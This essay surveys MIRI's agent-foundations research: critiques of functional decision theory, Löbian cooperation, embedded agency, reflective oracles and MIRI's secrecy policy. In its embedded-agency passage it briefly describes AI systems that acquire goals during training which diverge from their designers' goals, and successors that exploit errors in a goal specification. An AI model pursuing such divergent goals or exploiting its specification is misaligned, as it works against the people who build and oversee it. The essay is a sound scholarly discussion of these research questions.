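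Some of Schwarz's complaints were about scholarship. Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, although Fisher and Gauthier had made similar proposals for similar reasons. They discussed mainly Judea Pearl's version of causal decision theory and ignored almost all the more detailed ones. They also treated it as settled that causal and evidential decision theory give wrong answers, which defenders of those theories deny. Schwarz knew of no case in which causal decision theory, properly spelled out, gave a wrong answer.

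### Whether the theory recommends needless losses

Schwarz also thought the theory was false. He imagined someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face such a threat again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat.

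The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, made the same objection with a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take, while the left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there after simulating the agent and predicting that she would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect. On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theory tells her to take the left box. He thought any acceptable theory should satisfy a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

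Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the comments that MacAskill was judging a bet by one unlucky result. People who would take the left-hand box even with a bomb in it will almost never find one there, and they save $100. Their policy does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing 10^26 dollars. Demski held that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that policies should be compared by how well they do over all the ways the situation could have gone.

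A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave a less gruesome example. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 or loses $1, but the predictor pays only people who would pay if they lost. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would keep her dollar after a loss, since paying would then gain her nothing. The predictor foresees this, so it never pays her when she wins. Someone who honors the bet gains an average of 50 cents a toss.

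Another commenter pointed out that the answer to MacAskill's case depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, the real agent can safely follow a policy of taking the left-hand box only when it is empty, and a functional theorist would avoid the bomb. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A purely selfish person might then reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and pay the $100. The commenter thought this was a difficulty for a theory of human choice, but less so for AI systems, which need not have such selfish goals.

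The replies show that functional decision theorists do better on average over all the situations a problem allows for, but not what someone should do once she knows which situation she is in, which is what Schwarz and MacAskill were asking. Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its answer from premises the other accepted.

He thought functional decision theory could fail even when judged by average results. In his example, a man would be miserable if he had children, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up much worse off than a causal decision theorist would. Heighn, who defends the theory, answered that this case is unfair to it.

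Yudkowsky and Soares claimed superiority for functional decision theory only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem and not on which theory she follows. They admitted that they couldn't define fairness exactly. Suppose someone copies a functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The theorist always loses, even though the rule is stated only in terms of behavior. Schwarz and MacAskill both concluded that the claim of superiority had little force without a neutral definition of fairness.

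Both critics also explained the appeal of functional decision theory's answers in another way. MacAskill pointed out that a causal decision theorist can judge characters as well as actions, so she can say that paying the blackmailer is the right act but that it is better to be the sort of person who refuses. Schwarz would design a successful agent to follow causal decision theory and either care about others or have enough pride to resist blackmail. Demski replied that causal decision theorists would choose to become functional decision theorists before facing many of these problems, whereas functional decision theorists would not want to change. That is an advantage if a correct theory must recommend its own use, but some causal decision theorists deny that it must.

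### Which computations count as the same

A functional decision theorist needs to know which things in the world depend on her algorithm. MacAskill argued that there is often no fact of the matter. Suppose a foreign calculator gives the same answers as an ordinary one, except that it puts a minus sign before positive answers and omits it from negative ones. The two machines compute different things if the minus sign means the same in both places, but the same thing in different notation if the foreign convention is reversed. The physical workings of the machines are the same under either convention. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would similarly depend on how someone interprets its output, and so would the right choice in Newcomb's problem.

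Demski called this "obviously a big challenge". He thought people also need facts about which computations are running for other reasons, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, if suffering is a matter of computation. He also suggested that an agent could treat such dependence as part of its subjective model of the world, much as Bayesians treat probability. Neither answer gives a way to tell when two processes count as the same.

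MacAskill also worried that most predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, a functional decision theorist would regard this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though justifying taking one box was a large part of the theory's motivation. Levinstein and Soares had accepted a similar result in an example where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color, so a functional decision theorist takes both. Demski thought that taking both might well be right when the prediction is so crude.

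This raises the problem of where to draw the line between correlation and prediction. MacAskill imagined a series of cases where a physical process that merely correlates with people's choices gradually becomes more like a mind that predicts them. At some point a tiny change would switch the theory's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski replied that every theory has such thresholds, because a slight change in the value of an option can make it the best one. This answers the complaint about sudden changes but leaves open where this particular threshold lies, so the theory gives no definite recommendation in cases near it.

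### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. When a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her algorithm produced a different output, she is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, or a counterlogical when the impossibility is logical, as it is here. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their theory's main drawback was the lack of a satisfactory account of these suppositions. In their formal version, the agent starts with a diagram of what depends on the algorithm, and they did not know how she could work out such a diagram herself.

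Schwarz doubted that anyone could supply the missing account. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible and accept whatever follows, but everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasoned this way, supposing that the theory recommended taking both boxes would imply both that the second box was empty and that it contained a million dollars. Schwarz also argued that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if it supposes something that contradicts elementary arithmetic while still believing the arithmetic. He asked whether an agent that supposes the algorithm gives a different answer to one problem may assume that its answers to other problems stay the same. MacAskill added that if arithmetic were different, the laws of physics would be too, so the agent would be imagining a world without atoms.

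Demski thought that logical induction largely answered the point about coherence, but he conceded that it did not provide the suppositions the theory needs. He argued that the rival theories cannot avoid this problem either. He reasoned that because physics is mathematical, a causal decision theorist who imagines a different physical event is ultimately imagining a different mathematical fact. An evidential decision theorist faces the problem when the agent is a computer program that can prove what it will do.

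Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is the most constructive response from an academic philosopher, although Kocurek himself prefers causal decision theory. He distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm". If the phrase names the particular function that the agent runs, then supposing a different output is supposing an impossibility. If it means whichever algorithm the agent has, she need only suppose that she had a different one, which is possible. The second reading suits people better because they rarely know exactly how they make decisions, and Kocurek thinks it gives the answers that defenders of functional decision theory want in the standard cases. But an agent that is certain which function it runs, such as an AI system that can read its own source code, must still suppose an impossibility.

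Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and rejected it. They argued that the agent would still have to imagine that predictors who had studied her real algorithm behaved as if she had a different one. This argument seems hasty for Newcomb's problem, because if the agent had been built differently, a reliable predictor would have studied that different agent. The objection is stronger for twins, because one twin could have had a different algorithm while the other kept hers, and the first would then have no reason to expect their choices to match.

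Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even for agents who know their own code. He proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, so that the theorist can describe the agent's beliefs with ordinary, coherent probabilities. He concedes that his proposal is incomplete, since it doesn't settle which changes of meaning are reasonable. Still, it suggests that Schwarz's argument about coherence is not decisive.

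### Whether the critiques support Dewey's diagnosis

Schwarz's account supports what Dewey said about communication. He wrote that the journal rejected the paper mainly because it was not clear and accurate enough, and that a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made it publishable. Levinstein and Soares published much the same theory in a well-known journal.

Schwarz gives less support to the idea that social dynamics were responsible. He denied that the journal had rejected Yudkowsky and Soares because they were outsiders, and he admired much of Yudkowsky's other writing. MacAskill presented his critique as a sign of respect. Neither man can speak for philosophers who never read the papers, and MacAskill noted that academic decision theorists had said very little about the theory in public. *Functional Decision Theory* came out after Dewey wrote, so the lack of objections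 that encouraged him may only have meant that few philosophers had seen the theory stated in full.

Ridicule may also have played a part. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a blogger who opposes functional decision theory reports not knowing a single academic decision theorist who accepts it, and says that people who know the subject greet it with "derision and laughter". Levinstein had defended the theory in print, so the first claim is at best nearly true. If such laughter is common, it could discourage philosophers from reading the arguments, but it could equally be their reaction after reading them.

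Neither explanation accounts for the objections. Clearer writing would not change what the theory implies someone should do about the bomb, or provide an account of counterpossibles. These are ordinary philosophical reasons for not accepting a theory, and Dewey's diagnosis did not allow for them.

According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), virtually all analytic philosophers who sympathize with the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's writings, complain that its members make philosophical mistakes, especially about decision theory. One reader replied, without giving names or figures, that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work at least partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some version of functional decision theory. If this is true, counting only professors understates support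 for the theory, but philosophers who chose to work at AI companies may have been unusually receptive to it.

Even if most philosophers rejected functional decision theory, that would not prove it wrong. They have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so a large share of them must be mistaken. A theory can also advance a subject without converting many people. Schwarz granted that the paper made a significant point, and Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) lists the theory as one of the rivals that agree with evidential decision theory about Newcomb's problem. Philosophers now treat it as a position worth naming and sometimes worth repairing. That is more than Dewey could point to in 2017, but less than he expected of a very significant step forward. The theory's resemblance to Fisher's and Gauthier's work also makes it less of an advance. Dewey's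 example therefore gives little reason to think that machine-learning researchers overlooked something valuable in agent foundations.

### Game theory and AI agents

MIRI's work on decision theory also led to results about programs that read each other's source code before playing a game. Game theorists call a stable combination of such programs a program equilibrium. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each of two programs cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Each needs a proof about the other, so it might seem that neither could begin.

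Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, removes the difficulty. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement is provable. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. One can prove this implication from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit them, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate.

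Real programs can search only a limited number of proofs. Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind logical induction, proved a version of Löb's theorem that allows for this. Soares counted the result among MIRI's most interesting because it showed that realistic programs that are not identical can cooperate in a single round without being exploitable. MIRI later announced that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* had published Critch's paper, which he first wrote while working at MIRI. The journal's referees could accept it without taking a side on functional decision theory, because the theorem only describes what certain programs will do. It needs no account of impossible suppositions, since the programs act on proofs that exist.

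Some researchers outside MIRI used functional decision theory in their own work. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, written at the University of Central Florida, simulated a population in which functional decision theorists compete with followers of the other two theories, and released the code. Topper also found that the theory does well in classical game-theory problems and argued for extending it to human choices. A simulation makes the theory more concrete, but it can't settle the dispute with its critics. Schwarz had already agreed that selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed the theory, and he and MacAskill both pointed out that this kind of success depends on the environment.

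These questions are more practical for AI systems than for people, because a company can run many copies of one language model, and an AI agent may well have to deal with an exact copy of itself. In an online discussion, *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, one commenter considered what Anthropic should tell its model Claude about decision theory. The commenter thought it would probably be "dangerously suboptimal" to have Claude follow functional decision theory exactly, because the theory has known problems, and understood MIRI to be confident only that the right theory belongs to a broader family called logical decision theory. They preferred to explain to Claude what a good theory should achieve, including how it should correctly handle choices that depend on the same computation. The commenter openly credited MIRI, but the proposal is about what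 to tell a model and is not evidence of how any model makes decisions.

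## Embedded agency: a clear statement of problems that few machine-learning researchers adopted

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) traced MIRI's seemingly unrelated problems in logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors to one source. The standard theories place an agent outside the world it acts on, but a real agent is part of that world. They had put the first versions online in 2018, including a shorter, hand-drawn one, and substantially revised all of them in 2020.

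"Embedded Agency" introduces the idea with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Hutter's AIXI is an agent of this kind. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it could not exist inside any of them.

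Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller between her and it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can alter herself, and she is made of parts that may work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant felt that they understood how Alexei works and wanted to understand Emmy equally well. They divided the subject into four overlapping problems.

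### Four difficulties for an agent inside its world

In decision theory, the difficulty is that an agent that can reason about itself may know what it will do, which makes it unclear what would happen if it did something else. Suppose a program has access to its own code and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

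Given enough time to search, this sensible-looking program always takes the $5. If the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing" were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the statement would be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem, the result that lets two programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, it is provable.

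Demski and Garrabrant admitted that they had cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. A program that looked for the shortest proofs first would take the $10 here, though it could still go wrong in a world that was harder to predict. An engineer might prefer to have the agent occasionally try a random action and learn from the result. This often works, but it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. An applicant for a security guard job might get away with a single random theft, but an interviewer who could read the applicant's source code would never hire one whose policy was to steal.

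The second problem is how to build a model of the world that fits inside the agent. Theorems about learning usually assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and without that assumption a learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a learner thinks that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The learner will keep switching between being more than 99.9% sure of one hypothesis and being just as sure of the other. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair fixes this example. An agent inside the world can't add the true hypothesis in the same way, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent and its description.

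Robust delegation is the problem of making a more intelligent successor that still serves the original agent's goals. The original has to describe those goals, and a capable successor will exploit any error in the description. Suppose the successor ranks plans by a score that adds random error to each plan's true value, and that the values and the errors follow the same bell curve. On average, the true value of the top-scoring plan will be only half as far above the average as its score is. The more plans the successor searches, the larger this gap becomes. This is one form of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable when someone optimizes for it.

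The last problem, subsystem alignment, is keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. An agent trying to save the world might create a helper whose only goal is to make money, and the helper might propose plans that make money but destroy the world. The agent could also create such a helper by accident. Machine learning is a search through possible programs, and the program it finds may pursue a goal that matched the designers' goal only during training. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who often want other things.

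### What Rohin Shah accepted and doubted

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, worked on alignment from the machine-learning side and wrote a weekly newsletter about the field. In *Alignment Newsletter 31* (2018), he praised the introduction to the sequence as intuitive and easy to understand and strongly recommended reading all of it. His opinion of the problems depended on how closely they resembled ones he already knew.

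Shah was least hopeful about decision theory, though he warned that he had not thought about it much. People seem to answer questions like "what if I took the other bill?" by building causal models of parts of the world. When they disagree about what would happen if a country legalized drugs, they are disagreeing about such a model. Shah therefore doubted that anyone would find a uniquely correct way to reason about actions not taken. He accepted that causal models would struggle with Newcomb's problem but was unsure whether that mattered.

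He worried more about the problem of a learner whose hypotheses are all false. This problem was among those that confused him most, because machine-learning systems with the wrong kind of model can fail badly and he knew of no good approximate remedy. Robust delegation was much closer to his own research on how an AI system can learn what a person wants.

Rohin Shah agreed most strongly about programs that acquire their own goals during training. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he put the chance that the first human-level AI would contain such an inner optimizer at about 70%, assuming that it came within two decades and from essentially current techniques. But he expected its goals and intelligence to be learned heuristics too tangled to separate neatly. He also doubted that every helper with a narrow task would pursue it without limit. For example, writing his newsletter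 was a subgoal of his own, but he did not keep rechecking every word until he sent it.

Garrabrant had given readers like Shah little practical reason to change fields. His afterword presented embedded agency mainly as something to be curious about and said there was no clear path from its problems to particular failures of AI systems. He feared that researchers who looked only for direct ways to prevent failures would keep relying on confused concepts. Shah approved of research driven by curiosity and did not want all of MIRI's staff to move to applied work, but he was less confident than MIRI that a clean theory of embedded agents existed.

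### The dispute over "realism about rationality"

Ngo, who was then skeptical of agent foundations, had named this disagreement in September 2018, shortly before the sequence appeared. He defined "realism about rationality" as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness" (quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*). Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness but cannot give a simple equation for it, because an organism's fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was probably messy in the same way, since it is messy in people, animals and neural networks.

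Demski replied that his own view was closer to the comparison with fitness, and that MIRI's research did not depend much on the answer. He wanted a theory of agents like the theory of evolution, which explains why animals resemble one another even though biologists cannot calculate a particular animal's fitness. He also denied that agent foundations was a study of perfect reasoners. MIRI had inherited perfect rationality from older theories and was trying to find out which parts of it still applied to a physical agent with limited computing power. Ngo thought the idea of a perfectly fit organism was incoherent and that perfect rationality might be too, in which case he doubted that MIRI's approach would get far.

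Shah restated the question in terms of engineering, where people build complicated things by stacking reliable ideas on top of one another. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python, for example, can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code underneath. An imprecise idea can still be useful for something directly related to it, but the errors add up when people build on it. MIRI's theory would have to improve machine learning first and, through it, the advanced systems that machine learning might produce. Shah thought only a very precise theory could help that indirectly, and he did not expect one. Demski answered that security experts manage without exact models of their attackers and instead look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

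Shah agreed with Demski that researchers could learn more about ideal reasoning, and partly agreed that this knowledge would help people build AI systems they understood better, but he did not think it would come in time. Demski was also pessimistic about that, but he was much more pessimistic about aligning AI without such knowledge, so he worked on the assumption that it could be found. Shah told AI Impacts that, before allowing for other researchers' opinions, he saw roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He expected developers to notice problems and fix them. As in 2016, MIRI and its critics disagreed at least as much about how AI would develop as about the research.

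### Four arguments and their critics

Part of the confusion arose because people gave different reasons for this research. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four. The first is modest, but the other three are meant to show that nobody can align advanced AI without such research.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Who has made it | Objections |
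|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge useful for safety | Wei Dai | It might advance AI more than safety (Dai) |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski | Imprecise concepts are too remote from real systems (Shah); other research also clarifies concepts (Ngo) |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one safe system from the ground up | Demski, who thinks such a theory possible | Good reasoning is too messy for one (Shah, Christiano); engineers could not use it (Dewey) |
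| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any given system will behave | John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI | The same as for precise specification |

MIRI's staff mostly defended the research as "deconfusion", a way to become less confused about agency. They compared AI developers without a theory of agency to engineers trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. The critics mostly attacked the search for a precise theory. Dewey, for example, objected that ideal theories are hard to apply to real systems, which is a stronger objection to someone who promises a usable theory than to someone who hopes to be less confused. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had made the argument from prediction, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI.

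Shah's objection does apply to deconfusion, because he thought that clearer but imprecise concepts would also be of little use so far from real systems. He made an exception for ideas that bear directly on AI, such as whether people could simply unplug a dangerous system. The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer agent foundations to other safety research. Even Dai, who made that argument, said he had stopped his own work on decision theory partly because it might speed up AI.

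### Reflective oracles

Some safety researchers described MIRI's problems without working on them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter, covers decision-making by agents that are physically part of their world. Koen Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the embedded agency agenda "highly speculative", because it would make the risks manageable only after breakthroughs on long-standing conceptual puzzles. Holtman preferred to base his own safety design on established engineering techniques. AI companies published little in this area. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists only two company papers under "safety by design", the heading that covers agent foundations.

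One technical idea, the reflective oracle, did attract sustained work. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation will never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. A program that could always predict others would also lead to a contradiction if someone wrote a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided both problems with an imaginary device. Programs can query it to find out whether a given program, which may itself use the device, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. The device returns the correct answer if the probability is above or below that number, and may return a random answer if the two are equal. When the program that does the opposite of its prediction queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one-half, the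 device returns yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. There is no contradiction, because the device may return a random answer when the probability is exactly one-half.

This device solved a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two players each list the strategies the other might use, then work out their best response. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, their own best response may change to one missing from the first player's list, and so on. Game theorists say that a player has a grain of truth if the opponent's real strategy is on that player's list.

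Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the list of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Such a program can also compute a player's best response to this list, so that response is already on the list. Each player can therefore reason about others who are just as powerful. Soares had suggested this game theory paper for Open Philanthropy's review, and Leike repeated the result in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

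Leike and Taylor returned to the subject nine years later with Hutter and Cole Wyeth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), they showed that players with a grain of truth eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. For some reflective oracles, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. But all the players must share one oracle, which the researchers found hard to justify. They suggested that this might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

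These papers show that MIRI's idea was good enough for experts on ideal agents to keep using it. They are weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers in general, because the researchers involved came from MIRI or from the small group working on AIXI and related theories.

### A large laboratory takes up the problem

A broader group has since built on the idea of embedded agency. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) cite Demski and Garrabrant for the change of viewpoint central to their theory. Twelve of the thirteen authors are on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and the other is Hutter, now at Google DeepMind.

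Meulemans and colleagues started from a practical difficulty in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. The usual methods assume that the environment behaves the same way over time. This assumption fails when the environment contains other systems that are also learning, and to predict them, an agent must account for their predictions of it. The researchers therefore give the agent beliefs about whole universes that include itself. Because the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, its choices can give it evidence about what similar agents will do.

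A prisoner's dilemma shows how this changes behavior. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent assigns probability q to the other player making the same choice, it expects 2q points from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting. It should cooperate if q is above three-quarters, so it should cooperate with an exact copy, for which q is 1. The agent also has a general reason to expect some similarity, because a universe containing two similar programs takes less code to describe than one containing two unrelated programs, and the theory gives simpler universes more weight.

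This reasoning is evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues defend as rational for embedded agents. They took up MIRI's problem but adopted an answer that MIRI had rejected in favor of functional decision theory. They also built on the work on reflective oracles, proving that there is a different construction that can reason about universes containing agents that use it too. Under certain conditions, their agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium that allows cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts defection.

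The theory deals with copies and mutual prediction, which belong to the first two of Demski and Garrabrant's problems. It does less about the problem of an agent being smaller than its world. Its ideal agent starts with beliefs about every computable universe, which no agent inside a universe could store, and this was one of the main complaints about AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also wanted to give AI systems better social abilities, whereas MIRI wanted to make them safe. They suggest that their theory is a useful model of current AI agents, since these run on networks that can predict both observations and actions, but a theoretical model is still some way from improving those agents.

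Few machine-learning researchers adopted embedded agency as a program. They were more receptive to the parts that resembled their own problems, such as learning what people want and preventing training from producing unwanted goals. But the Google paper weakens the inference Dewey drew from the lack of advocates in 2017. Some of the earlier neglect may have been due to timing, since engineers had less reason to think about copies of an agent then.

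## The undisclosed research of 2017 to 2020 and the statement that it had largely failed

While Demski and Garrabrant were publicly explaining embedded agency, MIRI was putting its largest effort into research that it kept private. It began this research in early 2017 and announced in December 2020 that it had largely failed. The announcement concerned a separate line of research from agent foundations, but many people later remembered it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations.

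### What MIRI disclosed about the research

In November 2018 MIRI (2018) published a long account of the new directions, written mostly from Soares's point of view and without the technical details. The research grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. Gradient descent works on a huge range of tasks, but it produces networks whose reasoning even their designers can't easily follow. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as broadly and that people could understand and align from the start. It did not expect this method to match machine learning for speed or efficiency.

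MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The remaining theme was experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet turned into programs. Staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language that appeals to mathematically minded programmers, and often drew on type theory, which lets a computer check that the parts of a program fit together before it runs.

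The new research used different tools but still had much in common with agent foundations. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited about logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Both programs aimed at "deconfusion", but the new one used software to test ideas, so good engineers could contribute. Previously, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with the help of an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares also reported that, while working on the new directions, he had solved the original version of an agent foundations problem about how a system can trust its successor. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but it had still not appeared more than a year later.

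MIRI guessed that most outsiders would find the research of academic interest only. It conceded that the evidence of progress came mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations.

### MIRI's reasons for keeping results private

Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI did not describe any committee or procedure for making that decision. MIRI (2019) wrote in its fundraising appeal that it had a flat management structure and trusted researchers to form their own views of the problem, and that Soares thought about nondisclosure in a similar way. Some staff kept publishing. One MIRI-funded researcher said that the policy did not directly affect them and that they made the vast majority of their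 work public.

One reason for the policy was the risk of speeding up AI, which Soares explained by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 2 and 3 is given as between 1.41 and 1.74. This shows how large the error might be, but it doesn't make any computation faster. Soares said that if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. His other example was probability theory, which can't sort photographs by itself, but which researchers relied on to develop the methods that can. MIRI thought its own results might lead to more powerful AI in the same indirect way, and it could not tell in advance which ones would.

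This worry is consistent with Soares's statement that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's theories, provided the danger lies many years ahead. MIRI acknowledged that the danger mattered less if advanced AI was close, because its ideas would have little time to influence anyone. Yet MIRI was in a hurry because AI might be close. Its staff disagreed about how much time was left, so Soares wanted a policy that would be safe either way.

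Soares also thought secrecy made it easier to think. Researchers who feared that some ideas might be dangerous tended to avoid exploring them until they had considered the consequences, and he believed that many of the best ideas might be among the ones they avoided. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, and retreats may help for other reasons. MIRI (2020) later observed that small retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and short duration.

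Another reason for the policy was that MIRI wanted to spend its time on research rather than on explaining half-formed ideas. Soares compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He argued that most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. But the comparison also counts against the policy, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, and under nondisclosure only people already working at MIRI could have built on its notes in that way.

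Soares also wanted to escape the influence of publication. He knew of no AI venue that would accept a paper whose message was that its authors had been confused about something and were now a little less confused. He had to present his papers as something else to get them published, and he apologized that the ones he had written explained their purpose badly. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made much the same complaint in 2016.

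By 2018 MIRI had also stopped trying to persuade machine-learning researchers to take the dangers of AI more seriously. It thought most other people motivated by those dangers were already working on persuasion, and that its own staff were better at research. Money was also less scarce than before, so MIRI could risk disappointing some donors. It therefore knowingly gave up much of its chance to improve its standing in the field.

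### The costs of secrecy

MIRI said it expected that keeping its research private would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and would reduce how much it helped researchers elsewhere. It called these drawbacks substantial but thought the research would still go faster overall.

The most serious harm from the secrecy was probably the loss of outside criticism. In 2016 a reviewer had found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs and suggested roughly the repair that its researchers later made. Outsiders could not do this for work they had not seen. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows research down significantly, whereas MIRI had predicted that secrecy would speed its work up. He knew that some people at MIRI disagreed with him. He had also never been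 clear about how secret work was supposed to help. MIRI's idea was always that something would happen if its researchers came up with something good enough, but he did not know what. Demski had just lost his job at MIRI when he wrote this, which may have affected his view, but he had seen the policy from the inside.

Defenders of the policy replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was open. One said in an online discussion that most of academia and industry had shown no interest. MIRI had written many formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them, and hardly anyone had read or built on them. A few outsiders, such as Christiano and Dai, did engage with the research, but they mostly said they didn't see why it would work, which is less useful than showing where it fails.

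Another participant pointed out an exception, the reviews that had influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. The defender agreed that such reviews were a good reason for MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years. The reply therefore shows that MIRI had fewer readers to lose than most research groups, but the few it had were useful. It also leaves out later readers. The Google researchers who built on embedded agency in 2025 could do so because Demski and Garrabrant had published it years earlier.

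In a widely read review of alignment research in 2019, written to compare organizations for donors, the author objected that a group should not receive money just because it says it is doing good things. The author thought MIRI's silence could also mean that its researchers had produced nothing worth publishing, were fooling themselves that they had exciting secrets, or were hiding something bad. The author considered MIRI's staff intelligent and probably sincere, but added that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

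The same author worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to newcomers. The policy's defender found it funny that anyone would accuse MIRI, in successive paragraphs, of having no good research and of hiding its best research. But both worries are reasonable for someone who can't find out which is true. The defender responded better to the suspicion of bad faith by pointing out that MIRI had volunteered that its progress was disappointing. An organization using secrecy to mislead donors would more likely have said everything was going well.

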